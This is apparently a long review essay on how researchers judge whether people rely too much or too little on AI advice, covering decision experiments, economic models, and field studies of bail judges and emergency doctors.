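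The main problem is that participants can't work out from the confidence figure how likely a delay is. Suppose the AI shows 70% confidence for 100 flights. It predicts that 80 will be punctual, and 64 of them are. It predicts that the other 20 will be late, and 6 of them are. Overall it is right 70 times, so the figure is accurate on average. But when the AI predicts a delay with "70%" confidence, the flight is late only 30% of the time, and the best response is to book it. A participant who reads the figure as a 70% chance of delay will turn down all 20 flights, and the researchers will count 14 of these decisions as overreliance. Hullman and colleagues would fix this by giving a confidence figure that is accurate for each kind of prediction separately, and by telling participants that it is.

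Even with better information, the researchers' measure would be misleading because it is based on the outcomes of decisions. Suppose people accept 70% of the AI's predictions without explanations and 90% with them, regardless of whether the predictions are right. The AI predicts 16 of the 20 flights correctly, so explanations increase the number of wrong predictions people accept from 2.8 to 3.6 and the number of right ones from 11.2 to 14.4. Average earnings rise from $6.20 to $7.40, so the people who see explanations are closer to the best policy, even though they would be classified as overreliant.

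### Ten studies out of 39

To find out how often studies have this problem, Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Seven dealt only with perceptions or matters of taste, such as music recommendations. The other 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants in at least one condition enough information to find the best answer. Seven of those 10 did so in every condition. Another 25 did not do so in any condition, and the last four didn't report enough detail to tell.

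A common fault was to tell participants how accurate the AI had been on test data and then show them cases on which its accuracy was different. Only 7 of the 39 studies analysed decisions with the scoring rule they had used to pay participants, and 14 paid a flat amount regardless of performance.

These counts depend on the judgment of two researchers, who divided the studies between them and discussed only the difficult ones. Another pair might have classified some studies differently, but the proportion is low enough that a few disagreements wouldn't change the conclusion. The studies also predate the widespread use of chatbots.

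If an experiment fails the criterion but assigned people at random, it can still show that an AI made them more accurate or that an explanation made them follow the AI more often, but not that a shortfall was their error.

### What people bring with them

Requiring an experiment to supply all this information may seem too strict, because real decision-makers have knowledge of their own. A frequent flyer knows roughly which airports cause delays, and a radiologist has seen thousands of scans.

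Hullman and colleagues reply that an experiment that relies on such knowledge also tests whether participants' beliefs happen to match the researchers' data. A traveller who knows a lot about winter delays could do badly on a sample of summer flights without reasoning badly. They propose recording each person's unaided judgment and treating it as another signal, as Guo and colleagues do, so that the best policy accounts for what people already know.

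The doctor's unaided judgment reflects what the doctor knows about the patients but not about the AI. A potential payoff calculated using that judgment therefore doesn't meet Hullman and colleagues' criterion unless participants had some way of learning where the AI fails.

People have their own aims too. Someone may vote to feel like a good citizen, or study a flight's details closely because they can't risk missing a wedding. Some researchers leave the scoring vague, hoping participants will behave as they would outside the laboratory. Hullman and colleagues object that participants will instead guess at different aims, which makes their decisions impossible to compare. They advise researchers interested in people's own values to describe behaviour without grading it. Outside the laboratory, the analyst often doesn't know what people are aiming for.

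The criterion should not excuse every kind of ignorance. A doctor who uses an AI for years without checking how well it does on unusual cases has arguably failed at part of the job, even if each diagnosis was reasonable given what the doctor knew. How serious that failure is depends on how hard it would have been to check.

### When working it out isn't worth the effort

*When Thinking Pays Off* gives an exact condition for when effort justifies deferring to an AI. Suppose a right answer earns $\gamma$, a wrong answer costs $\beta$, and solving the case oneself takes effort worth $\lambda$. If the AI is right with probability $P_{AI}$ and the person with probability $P_H$, accepting the AI's answer is at least as good as solving the case when

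$$P_{AI}\,\gamma - (1-P_{AI})\,\beta \;\geq\; P_H\,\gamma - (1-P_H)\,\beta - \lambda$$

which simplifies to

$$P_{AI} \geq P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

A rational person therefore defers more readily when the work is hard and when less depends on the answer.

A doctor can't know whether a case will be a disagreement before working it out, so we have to apply the condition to all 80 unusual cases. The doctor would get 64 of these right and the AI 48, so working one out gains the doctor 0.2 points on average. If the effort is as bad for the doctor as losing half a point, the doctor should accept the AI's answer in every unusual case. If the doctor also lost 4 points for each mistake, working out a case would gain a full point on average, and the doctor should do it. In a two-stage experiment, effort is mostly no longer an excuse, because the doctor has already worked out the case before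 seeing the AI's answer.

Whether deferring causes a loss depends on whose payoff we count. By deferring in the 80 unusual cases, the doctor saves effort worth 40 points and gives up 16 points, so the doctor is better off, but the patients lose 16 correct diagnoses. If a correct diagnosis is worth more than 2.5 points to the patient, the lost diagnoses outweigh the saved effort. The problem is then what the hospital rewards, and a course on the dangers of trusting AI would not solve it.

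### Paying people to think

*When Thinking Pays Off* proposes a bonus for correct answers that people work out themselves. A bonus of $\lambda/P_H$ cancels the effect of effort. For the doctor, this is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63 points per correct diagnosis.

The researchers tried bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify the objects in 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose one themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second group earned 3p, plus a fixed bonus of 3p if they had identified the object themselves. A third earned 3p, plus a targeted bonus of 6p that was available only when the AI's confidence was low. The maximum payment was £1.80 in every group.

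| Images | Accepted AI: no bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus | Correct: no bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and AI about equal | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| AI better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| People better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses made people accept the AI's answer much less often, including on images where it was better than they were. People may not have needed discouraging, because even without a bonus they declined the AI's answer in 27% of the cases where it was better and accepted it in only 22% of the cases where it was worse.

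In the middle row, people accepted the better AI far less often but became more accurate, probably because many of them chose to solve an image themselves and then entered the AI's answer anyway. When people chose to solve an image, their answers matched the AI's 45% of the time with the fixed bonus and 17% without one. Some matches were surely honest, because people and the AI often recognise the same object, but several participants admitted to copying the AI's answer for the money. The bonus therefore reduced recorded reliance more than it reduced the AI's influence.

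The evidence that the targeted bonus improved accuracy is weak. Overall accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, and the study reports that this is very unlikely to be chance (t = 5.04). But the difference is only 0.09 standard deviations, which with 60 people per group would normally give a t of about 0.5. The analysis gives more weight to people whose results are more precise and appears to treat those weights as additional data. By the same calculation, even the improvement on images where people were better could be chance, though the drop in acceptance is far too large to be.

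The targeted bonus also slowed people down, from 25.4 images in five minutes to 23.6. Multiplying by accuracy gives about 15.4 correct images per person, compared with 16.3 for people with no bonus. An employer who wanted the most correct answers in that time would do better without the bonus.

### An AI that is good only in places

People can also lose points because they know how good an AI is overall but not where it is good. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, places all possible tasks along a line and assumes that the AI knows the right answer at randomly scattered points. Between these points it has to interpolate, and its expected error is greatest in the middle of a wide gap. Using the AI on a task is worth

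$$1 - \frac{\text{expected squared error on that task}}{q}$$

where $q$ is the largest error at which the AI is still worth using. Not using it is worth zero.

A user who knows only the average error has to use the AI for everything or for nothing. Let $R$ be $q$ divided by the average error. Using the AI for everything is worth $1 - 1/R$, so it makes sense when $R$ is at least 1. A user who knew the error on each task would use the AI only where the error was below $q$.

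By Gans's formulas, the value of this extra knowledge depends heavily on how good the AI is. When $R$ is 1, the uninformed user gains nothing from the AI, while the informed user gains 0.34, about a third of what a flawless AI would be worth. When $R$ is 3, the uninformed user gains 0.67 and the informed user 0.68. An analyst with detailed records could calculate the informed user's payoff and report a gap of 0.34 when $R$ is 1, but the uninformed user couldn't have closed that gap.

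A published average can also make the AI look better than it is in use. Gans compares the AI to a bridge that alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long ones, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres over the walk. A benchmark that gives every gap in the AI's knowledge equal weight underestimates the error in the same way, because more tasks fall into the wide gaps. In Gans's model, the average error users encounter is twice what such a benchmark reports. Users who rely on the AI too much because they believed the benchmark have a prior loss that they didn't cause.

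People can learn where an AI is reliable by checking its answers, but they learn only about tasks similar to the ones they check. If they stop using the AI for some kind of work, they also stop learning how reliable it is for that work, and may not notice when a new version is better at it.

### Advice that ends the investigation

Doctors often see an AI's prediction before deciding whether to order more tests. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows that in such situations even accurate advice can lead a rational person to worse decisions. In the paper's model, someone receives advice, chooses how much more to find out, and then acts. Finding out more has a cost, which depends on how much uncertainty it removes. The gross value is the payoff from the final decision, and the net value is that payoff minus the cost of investigating.

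In their example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who is in one of three conditions. Leaving the patient untreated has a value of zero in all three.

| Condition | Chance | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

Without AI, the doctor investigates before deciding. The decisions are worth 0.364 per patient, and subtracting 0.244 for the investigation leaves a net value of 0.120.

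Now suppose an AI identifies every severe case without error. The doctor treats those patients, which is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300 per patient overall. Among the rest, one in three is low-risk and would benefit slightly from treatment. Finding out exactly who they are would gain a third of a point per remaining patient but take 0.64 points of effort, and a partial investigation isn't worth the effort either. So the doctor stops investigating and leaves all the remaining patients untreated. The net value rises from 0.120 to 0.300 because the doctor saves so much effort, but the decisions themselves are worth 18% less than before. Patients are therefore worse off on average, even though neither the AI nor the doctor made an error.

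Chen and colleagues also prove when this cannot happen. Let $G(b)$ be the gross value that a person ends up with if they start from belief $b$ and then investigate as much as suits them. Advice moves them from their prior belief $b_0$ to some new belief $b_y$, and these new beliefs average out to $b_0$. Advice leaves decisions at least as good on average if

$$\mathbb{E}[G(b_y)] \geq G(b_0)$$

This holds for every piece of advice and every prior exactly when $G$ is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. If the state has only two values, such as disease or no disease, $G$ is always convex, whatever the options and payoffs. The doctor in the running example therefore doesn't face this problem, at least if investigation costs take the form the model assumes.

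The fact-checking experiment, in which each statement was either true or false, fits this result. People who saw GPT-4o's probabilities consulted fewer outside sources, but their accuracy was still higher than without the AI. This is only a loose test, since real fact-checkers also misjudge evidence in ways that the theoretical model rules out.

When there are three or more conditions, a hospital that looked only at final diagnoses might blame the doctor for trusting the AI too much. Chen and colleagues recommend also recording the tests and searches that people do after seeing advice. If people are doing fewer of them, requiring or paying for them might help more than teaching doctors to be sceptical.

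### Six questions about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports a set of experiments that seem at first to be a clear case of human error. The researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers had chosen the questions to mislead it. In the fourth study, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

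In some conditions, participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by saying "I don't know". In the others, their answers didn't affect their pay.

| Study | Answers affect pay | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 35.7% | 6.4% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 43.6% | 2.6% | – | – |
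| 2 | No | 17.3% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| 2 | Yes | 21.1% | 1.8% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| 3 | No | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| 3 | Yes | 40.7% | 7.8% | 26.9% | 16.0% |
| 4 | No | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
| 4 | Yes | 39.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

With the AI, people almost stopped saying "I don't know" and gave far fewer right answers. They were also much more confident. In the second study, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 rose from 29.6 to 75.9 when people weren't paid for accuracy, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when they were.

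These participants bore the loss themselves, whereas the doctor who saves effort leaves the patients to bear it. By the stated payment rule, someone who answered "I don't know" to all six questions in the third study would have lost nothing, but people with the AI lost an average of about 36 cents, compared with 3 cents for people without it.

Whether it was sensible to delegate to the AI depends on what participants could have known about it. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was usually wrong, but the paper describes nothing that would have told participants how often this AI was right. They didn't know which model it was, and they couldn't have guessed from ordinary experience that the researchers had picked the questions because it failed on them.

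Ordinary experience with chatbots would have suggested trusting the AI. The researchers put the same questions to leading chatbots, and by the paper's answer key, ChatGPT and Gemini each gave an acceptable answer to five of the six. If participants expected this AI to do as well, their expected gain from following it would have been nearly 7 cents per question, and a confidence of about 75 would not have been excessive. But at most 2 of the 18 stored answers that participants could see from Step 3.5 Flash were acceptable. Much of the shortfall could therefore be what Hullman and colleagues call prior loss, which participants could not have avoided.

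The conditions without payment for accuracy can't show that participants made a mistake by relying on the AI. Participants were penalized no more for a wrong answer than for "I don't know", so they had nothing to lose by giving the AI's guess as their answer.

The effect of payment is better evidence that people were neglecting something they knew. In the third study, payment reduced the number of times people consulted the AI from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, and their accuracy rose although the AI's answers were no better. Some participants could evidently beat the AI when they had a reason to try. However, the effort condition also predicts this result for rational people, who should think harder when more money depends on the answer. The researchers expected access to the AI to weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but none of the three studies that tested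 this found clear evidence that it did.

A few of the AI's answers contained clues that they might be wrong. In one, the AI named Monica Bellucci as the lead actress in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but the lead is Paola Cortellesi. Someone who had seen the film and still accepted the rest of that answer was arguably careless. Participants with only a vague memory had little to check most of the other answers against.

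With a small change to the design, the researchers could give participants a fair chance. They could say that the AI gets about one in ten questions of this kind right, or show its answers to a dozen similar questions with the mistakes marked. Participants who still copied its answers would give up about 8 cents per question compared with saying "I don't know", even though they had the information to avoid that loss.

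## Decisions recorded outside experiments

Hospitals, courts and lenders keep records of far more decisions than any experiment could collect, and the people who made them were doing their real jobs. But the records usually lack four things that an analyst needs to tell overreliance from underreliance:

- The unaided judgment. Nobody asks a busy doctor to write down an answer before looking at the AI's prediction.
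- Everything the person saw. A doctor notices that a patient looks grey, and a judge hears how a defendant answers, but neither may end up in the file.
- The outcome of the option not taken. A lender never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.
- The payoff the person was pursuing. Court records don't show how a judge weighs a needless detention against a missed court date.

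Analysts can sometimes estimate the unaided judgment from decisions made without the AI. The other three gaps are harder to fill, and any of them can reverse a diagnosis.

### When the doctor sees more than the analyst

In the running example, Person A follows the AI in 54 of the 60 routine disagreements and 26 of the 40 unusual ones. If the hospital kept the doctors' first answers but recorded nothing that distinguishes routine cases from unusual ones, all 100 disagreements would look alike to the analyst. The best policy would then seem to be to follow the AI every time, which earns 60 points.

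Person A followed the AI in only 80 disagreements, so this analyst will conclude that Person A underrelies on it. But Person A earned 62 points, which is more than the supposed maximum. An analyst who could see the type of case would instead conclude that Person A overrelies on the AI. The type of case is private information, because the doctor knows it but it isn't recorded in the analyst's data.

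| | Disagreements in which they follow the AI | Points earned | Payoff gap without case type | Payoff gap with case type | Diagnosis without case type | Diagnosis with case type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 80 | 62 | −2 | 14 | Follows too rarely | Follows too often |
| Person B | 60 | 52 | 8 | 24 | Follows too rarely | Right rate, wrong cases |
| Trusting doctor | 90 | 64 | −4 | 12 | Follows too rarely | Follows too often |
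| Sceptical doctor | 40 | 64 | −4 | 12 | Follows too rarely | Follows too rarely |

A supervisor who believed the first analysis would tell all four to follow the AI every time. Person B would gain 8 points, and the other three would lose points.

The negative payoff gaps hint at the missing information, but they are easy to overlook. Person A's 2 extra points come entirely from the 20 disagreements in which they rejected the AI's answer and were right 11 times. Luck could easily produce that result, and the analyst would need about 2,000 disagreements for a surplus of this size to reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

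### Testing for knowledge outside the record

In 2023 Alur and colleagues proposed a more sensitive test of whether a person's decisions contain any information about the outcome beyond that in the recorded features. The analyst pairs up cases that look the same in the record, swaps the person's two decisions in a random selection of the pairs, and scores the result. After repeating this many times, the analyst compares the scores with the score of the real decisions. If the person used only the recorded features, plus some noise, swapping should make no difference on average. If the real decisions score better than nearly all the swapped ones, the person must have had information that was not in the record.

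In the running example, all disagreements look alike to the analyst, so the analyst can shuffle the decisions among all of them. Person A's decisions would earn 56 points on average after shuffling, 6 fewer than they actually earned. A difference of that size would reach the 5% threshold with about 165 disagreements. Person B's decisions earn 52 points with or without shuffling, because Person B picks cases without regard to their type.

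Someone can pass this test and still do worse than the AI. For example, a doctor who follows the AI in 40 routine disagreements and 15 unusual ones earns 58 points, fewer than the 60 for always following the AI. The doctor still passes, because shuffling would cut the score to 51. Similarly, Alur and colleagues found that emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding contained information that a standard risk score lacked. The score was still arguably more accurate than the doctors.

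The test shows that private information exists, but not whether it could improve on the AI. Guo and colleagues point out that an analyst can check this by reversing the roles in the complementary information value, treating the AI's predictions as the existing decisions and the person's decisions as the new signal. By this measure, Person A's choices add 2 points to what the AI would earn alone. The choices of the doctor who earned 58 add nothing, because the AI's answer is right 52% of the time even when that doctor rejects it.

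The test also requires the patients in each pair to be closely matched. If the record shows that one is sicker than the other, the doctor may pass just by reading the record.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The methods so far require the analyst to know who was right, which is often impossible in court. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody can know whether that defendant would have come back for trial. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases get an outcome. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) describes the same problem in medicine, where test results exist only for the patients whom doctors chose to test.

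Judges may detain some defendants for reasons that aren't in the file, so those defendants, had they been released, might have behaved differently from released defendants with the same age, charge and criminal record. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates which ignore such reasons can be badly biased.

A better method compares lenient and strict decision-makers. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. A strict judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 700, of whom 70 fail to appear. A lenient judge sees another 1,000 and releases 900, of whom 126 fail to appear. Since the two groups should be alike, at least 126 of the strict judge's 1,000 defendants would fail to appear if the court released them all. The number could be as high as 226 if all 100 people the lenient judge detained would have failed to appear. Subtracting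 the 70 failures among the defendants the strict judge released leaves between 56 and 156 of the 300 detained ones who would have failed to appear, or 19% to 52%. Without the lenient judge's data, the range would be 0% to 100%.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used differences in leniency among New York City judges to compare the judges with an algorithm. In the example, the analyst would start with the 900 people whom the lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known, and let the algorithm detain the 200 it considers riskiest. If those 200 include 80 of the 126 who fail to appear, the algorithm releases 700 people with 46 failures, compared with 70 for the strict judge. This comparison somewhat favours the algorithm, because the lenient judge had already detained 100 people, perhaps using private information. According to *Man and machine* (2026), Kleinberg and colleagues tried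 a range of assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that their algorithm predicted failures to appear better than the judges did and could reduce both detention and racial disparities.

In medicine, an untested patient's later health can partly replace the missing test result. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied emergency doctors deciding whether to test patients for a heart attack. If a doctor sends home someone who is having one, it has a fair chance of showing up in later records as a serious heart problem or a death. An analyst can therefore check whether untested patients with a high predicted risk later did badly. This evidence is imperfect because a patient can recover without treatment or have an unrelated heart attack a week later. The two researchers also argued that staffing makes doctors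 more likely to order tests on some days of the week than others, which allows the same kind of comparison as between lenient and strict judges.

### Choices that no payoff could justify

Even when every outcome is known, a judge who seems to make mistakes might just have different priorities from those the analyst assumes. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) allows for this by testing for decisions that no payoff function in a broad class could justify, whatever private information the judge had.

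The class covers any judge who dislikes both detaining people who would have appeared and releasing people who don't. Such a judge should release everyone whose risk seems below some threshold and detain everyone above it. The threshold depends on how bad the judge considers each mistake, and the analyst doesn't need to know it. Suppose 40% of the people this judge releases from a high-risk group fail to appear, while at most 25% of those the judge detains from a low-risk group would have failed to appear. If the judge's beliefs are accurate, the threshold has to be at least 40% to justify the releases and at most 25% to justify the detentions, so no threshold can justify both.

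Private information can't justify these decisions. If the judge had seen something outside the file that was a good reason to detain the low-risk defendants, more of them would have failed to appear than the upper limit of 25% allows.

The test takes five steps:

1. Choose which characteristics may affect the judge's payoff, such as race. Judges may then have a different threshold for each race.
2. Use other judges' cases to predict every defendant's risk from the record, and sort defendants of each race into ten groups by risk.
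3. For each group, calculate how often the defendants whom this judge released failed to appear.
4. Use more lenient judges to find the highest possible failure rate among those whom this judge detained.
5. Look for a high-risk group whose released members failed more often than the detained members of a low-risk group could have.

The first step involves what economists call an exclusion restriction, which means that the remaining characteristics may affect the judge's beliefs about risk but not the payoff. Without it, a judge could have a separate threshold for every combination of charge, age and record, and almost any pattern of decisions would be defensible. The test also needs the limit in the fourth step, because if every detained defendant might have failed to appear, the judge might have had perfect private information.

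In a 2022 working paper, Rambachan applies the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in New York City between 2008 and 2013, at least 5,000 each. After a correction for testing many judges, the decisions of six failed the test when the payoff could depend on no characteristics or only on race. Five failed when it could depend on race and age, and eight when it could depend on race and whether the charge was a felony. Letting the payoff depend on more characteristics should only make decisions easier to justify. The rise to eight probably occurs because the risk groups differ between versions of the test, which affects how easily it detects a mistake.

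The paper concludes from these results that at least 20% of New York's judges make systematic prediction mistakes, though it tested only 25 of the 265 judges in its data. A judge can pass the test and still make many mistakes, provided they stay within the bounds. A failure is convincing evidence of mistakes only if the exclusion restriction holds. For example, a judge who avoids jailing parents of young children might fail without misjudging anyone's risk if parenthood is related to something in the record.

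The judges who failed mostly reacted too little to the difference between very safe and very risky defendants. Rambachan estimates that letting an algorithm decide only those extreme cases would do at least as well as the judges, and up to 20% better on a measure that weighs failures to appear against detentions. Replacing the judges completely could make outcomes up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight each gets.

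Rambachan also points out that the simpler comparison by Kleinberg and colleagues pools all the judges, so it can show mistakes only if the judges share the same payoffs and private information.

The judges and doctors in these three studies made their decisions without seeing the predictions that researchers later compared with those decisions. The results show that people left predictive information unused, but they don't show whether people misplace their reliance on AI. Someone who ignores the warning signs in a criminal record might also ignore an algorithm based on that record, or might readily follow it. To find out, researchers need records of decisions made with algorithmic advice.

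### A randomised trial in court

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge decides whether to release an arrestee on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment is a simple scoring system based on age and criminal history, and a formula turns its scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of 1,891 cases. The researchers could also calculate it for the other half, so they knew how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation without the judge having seen it.

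| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matches the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge chooses signature bond, formula recommends bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge sets bail, formula recommends signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge sets bail (all cases) | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. If it never moved the judge away from the formula, the judge followed it in about 19% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed (5.6 out of 30.1). The margin of error is wide, from about 6% to 32%. The true influence may be larger, because a judge who sees the formula's advice in every other case can learn what it tends to recommend and apply that in the rest.

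Random assignment let the researchers test whether the advice improved decisions despite selective labels. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each half. Without advice, the judge gives signature bonds to 140 people who go on to miss court and 560 who don't. With advice, the numbers are 130 and 550. Both halves should contain the same number of people who would appear in court if released on a signature bond. With advice, 10 fewer of them get one, so 10 more must face needless bail. The advice therefore prevents 10 mistaken releases and causes 10 needless bail orders, leaving the number of errors unchanged. We can work this out without knowing how many needless bail orders there were in either half.

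*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier framework for the same trial, addresses more detailed questions about how each arrestee would respond to each decision. Answering them requires additional assumptions.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Following the formula alone would have led to needless bail considerably more often than the judge's decisions did. The researchers could only calculate a range for this comparison, because the formula never decided a case alone, but the range was narrow enough to favour the judge. Decisions from Llama 3, a language model, were also harsher than the judge's when the researchers gave it the same facts.

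On this evidence, the judge's low rate of reliance was not underreliance, because following the formula every time would have produced many more needless bail orders with no clear fall in mistaken releases. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that even the best simple rule for when to show the recommendation would cut the error rate by only about 1 percentage point.

The conclusion depends on the payoff. For violent crime, the judge is clearly better than the formula only if a needless bail order is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who goes on to commit such a crime. Many people would consider the violent crime more than three times as bad, and under that weighting the data don't show which is better. The formula's poor result may also come from its threshold rather than from how it ranks defendants by risk. It recommended bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in 25%.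 If it had recommended bail only for the riskiest 25%, it might have looked much better.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, remove the effect of the threshold by comparing each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. If a judge releases 80%, they ask how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does will do equally well at any release rate, so any difference comes from which defendants the judge releases.

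The data cover 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain, and other details such as the charges and whether the defendant had a home. Judges went against 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

To estimate what detained defendants would have done, Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. The two judges in the earlier example had failure rates of 10% when releasing 70% of defendants and 14% when releasing 90%, so a straight line would predict 16% if the court released everyone. The method gives a single figure instead of a range, but it relies on the line staying straight where there are no data.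 In the real court, many judges released nearly all of the lower-risk defendants, so the line didn't have to extend far.

At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. This finding depended on random assignment. When the researchers instead filled in the missing outcomes with the best and worst possible cases, the share of judges doing worse could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and used bounds for the rest, that share was at least 87%.

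Angelova and colleagues also report that 69% of judges did worse than releasing people at random. This figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. It depends on the estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, which is only slightly below the 15.9% among those the judges released. They conclude that the court could release everyone and have a lower misconduct rate. That is true of the rate per released defendant, but the total amount of misconduct would probably rise, from about 13 cases per 100 defendants at present, when 83% are released, to nearly 15 if all were released.

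The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so counting overrides would not have told them apart. The difference between them was private information. The researchers trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts. It imitates how judges use the record but leaves out everything else they respond to. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so whatever else they responded to was useful. The worse judges did worse than theirs, which suggests they were mostly adding noise.

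Some of that noise had identifiable causes. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges emphasised mental health, substance abuse and money. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but experience, political affiliation and legal training made no clear difference.

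For most of these judges, the results point to underreliance, because at the same release rate they would have done better by adopting the algorithm's ranking. But the study can't measure how much they relied on the algorithm, because nobody knows what they would have decided without it. Their unaided decisions might have been far worse. Release rates drop by almost 14 percentage points where the recommendation changes from release to detain, which suggests that judges respond to the advice. But the risk score on the report also changes from 5 to 6 at that point, so they may be responding to the score instead.

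Differences in aims seem unlikely to explain the result. The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the researchers found similar results when they examined missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes separately. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Bail is a bigger complication. Many defendants go free only if they can pay it, so a judge's apparent skill at choosing whom to release partly reflects who could pay.

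### When advice changes the payoff

Advice can also influence people without giving them new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding the recommendation changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's risk prediction stayed the same. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For instance, a judge might expect less blame for releasing someone who reoffends if the official advice was to release them.

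The decisions alone don't show whether these judges had come to trust the algorithm's accuracy. A judge who thinks the algorithm is useless could behave in the same way to avoid criticism, and better information about its error rate would not change that judge's decisions.

Elections offer more direct evidence that judges' aims can shift. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. The algorithm's accuracy presumably did not improve over those few weeks. Measuring these judges' reliance during election season would therefore have given a different result from measuring it a month later.

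Outside the courts, researchers most often observe people ignoring the advice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool for matching jobseekers to employment programmes and largely disregarded it. The same overview reports that a widely used hospital system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of patients with the condition while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

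Doctors who dismiss most of those alerts could be making a mistake or saving time for sicker patients. Suppose 7% of patients have sepsis. For every 100 patients, the system would then raise 18 alerts and catch about 2.3 cases, so roughly one alert in eight would be correct. For a doctor with no other information, following up every alert makes sense if missing a case of sepsis is more than about seven times as bad as an unnecessary check. Doctors at the bedside usually know more, but the hospital's log of dismissed alerts doesn't record what else they knew.
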